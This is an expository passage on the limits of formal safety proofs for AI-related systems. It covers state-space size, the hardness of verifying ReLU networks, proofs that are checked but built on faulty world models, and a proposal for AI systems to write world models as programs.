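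A good invariant can make the number of states irrelevant. A computer with one megabyte of memory has about 10^2,500,000 possible states, yet engineers can prove properties of its software without listing them, because programmers write software with a structure that the proof can follow.

Better proof-writing can't reduce the minimum size of an accurate finite abstraction, because Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer's lower bound applies no matter who chooses the cells. AI systems can help by finding proofs that don't need such an accurate abstraction, but some properties have no convenient invariant.

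Safety proofs for trained networks may also be very long. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network can produce a forbidden output is NP-complete. Under the standard assumption that NP differs from coNP, the shortest safety proofs for some networks must therefore grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the network. This is a worst-case result, and useful networks may be easier to verify. But a proof about a billion weights can be short only if the weights have some regularity it can exploit, and Gross and colleagues already found residues with no known pattern in small transformers.

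A checked proof can also prove the wrong statement. A mathematical conjecture is usually short, and experts agree on what it means, but a theorem about a power grid includes the whole world model, which may contain a mistake. If a faulty model of the cart has no possible starting states, "the cart always stays on the track" is trivially true, and the checker will accept the proof. As AI systems take over the search for proofs, more of the human work will be auditing models and specifications. Ammann makes this auditing a separate strand of ARIA's programme.

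These limits are a reason to have AI systems write world models as programs, with variables and rules that a proof can use, rather than try to prove properties of a video simulator directly. A large simulator could still be a source of candidate rules or test cases. The program would need separate evidence that it matches the physical system, because a safety proof would not show this.
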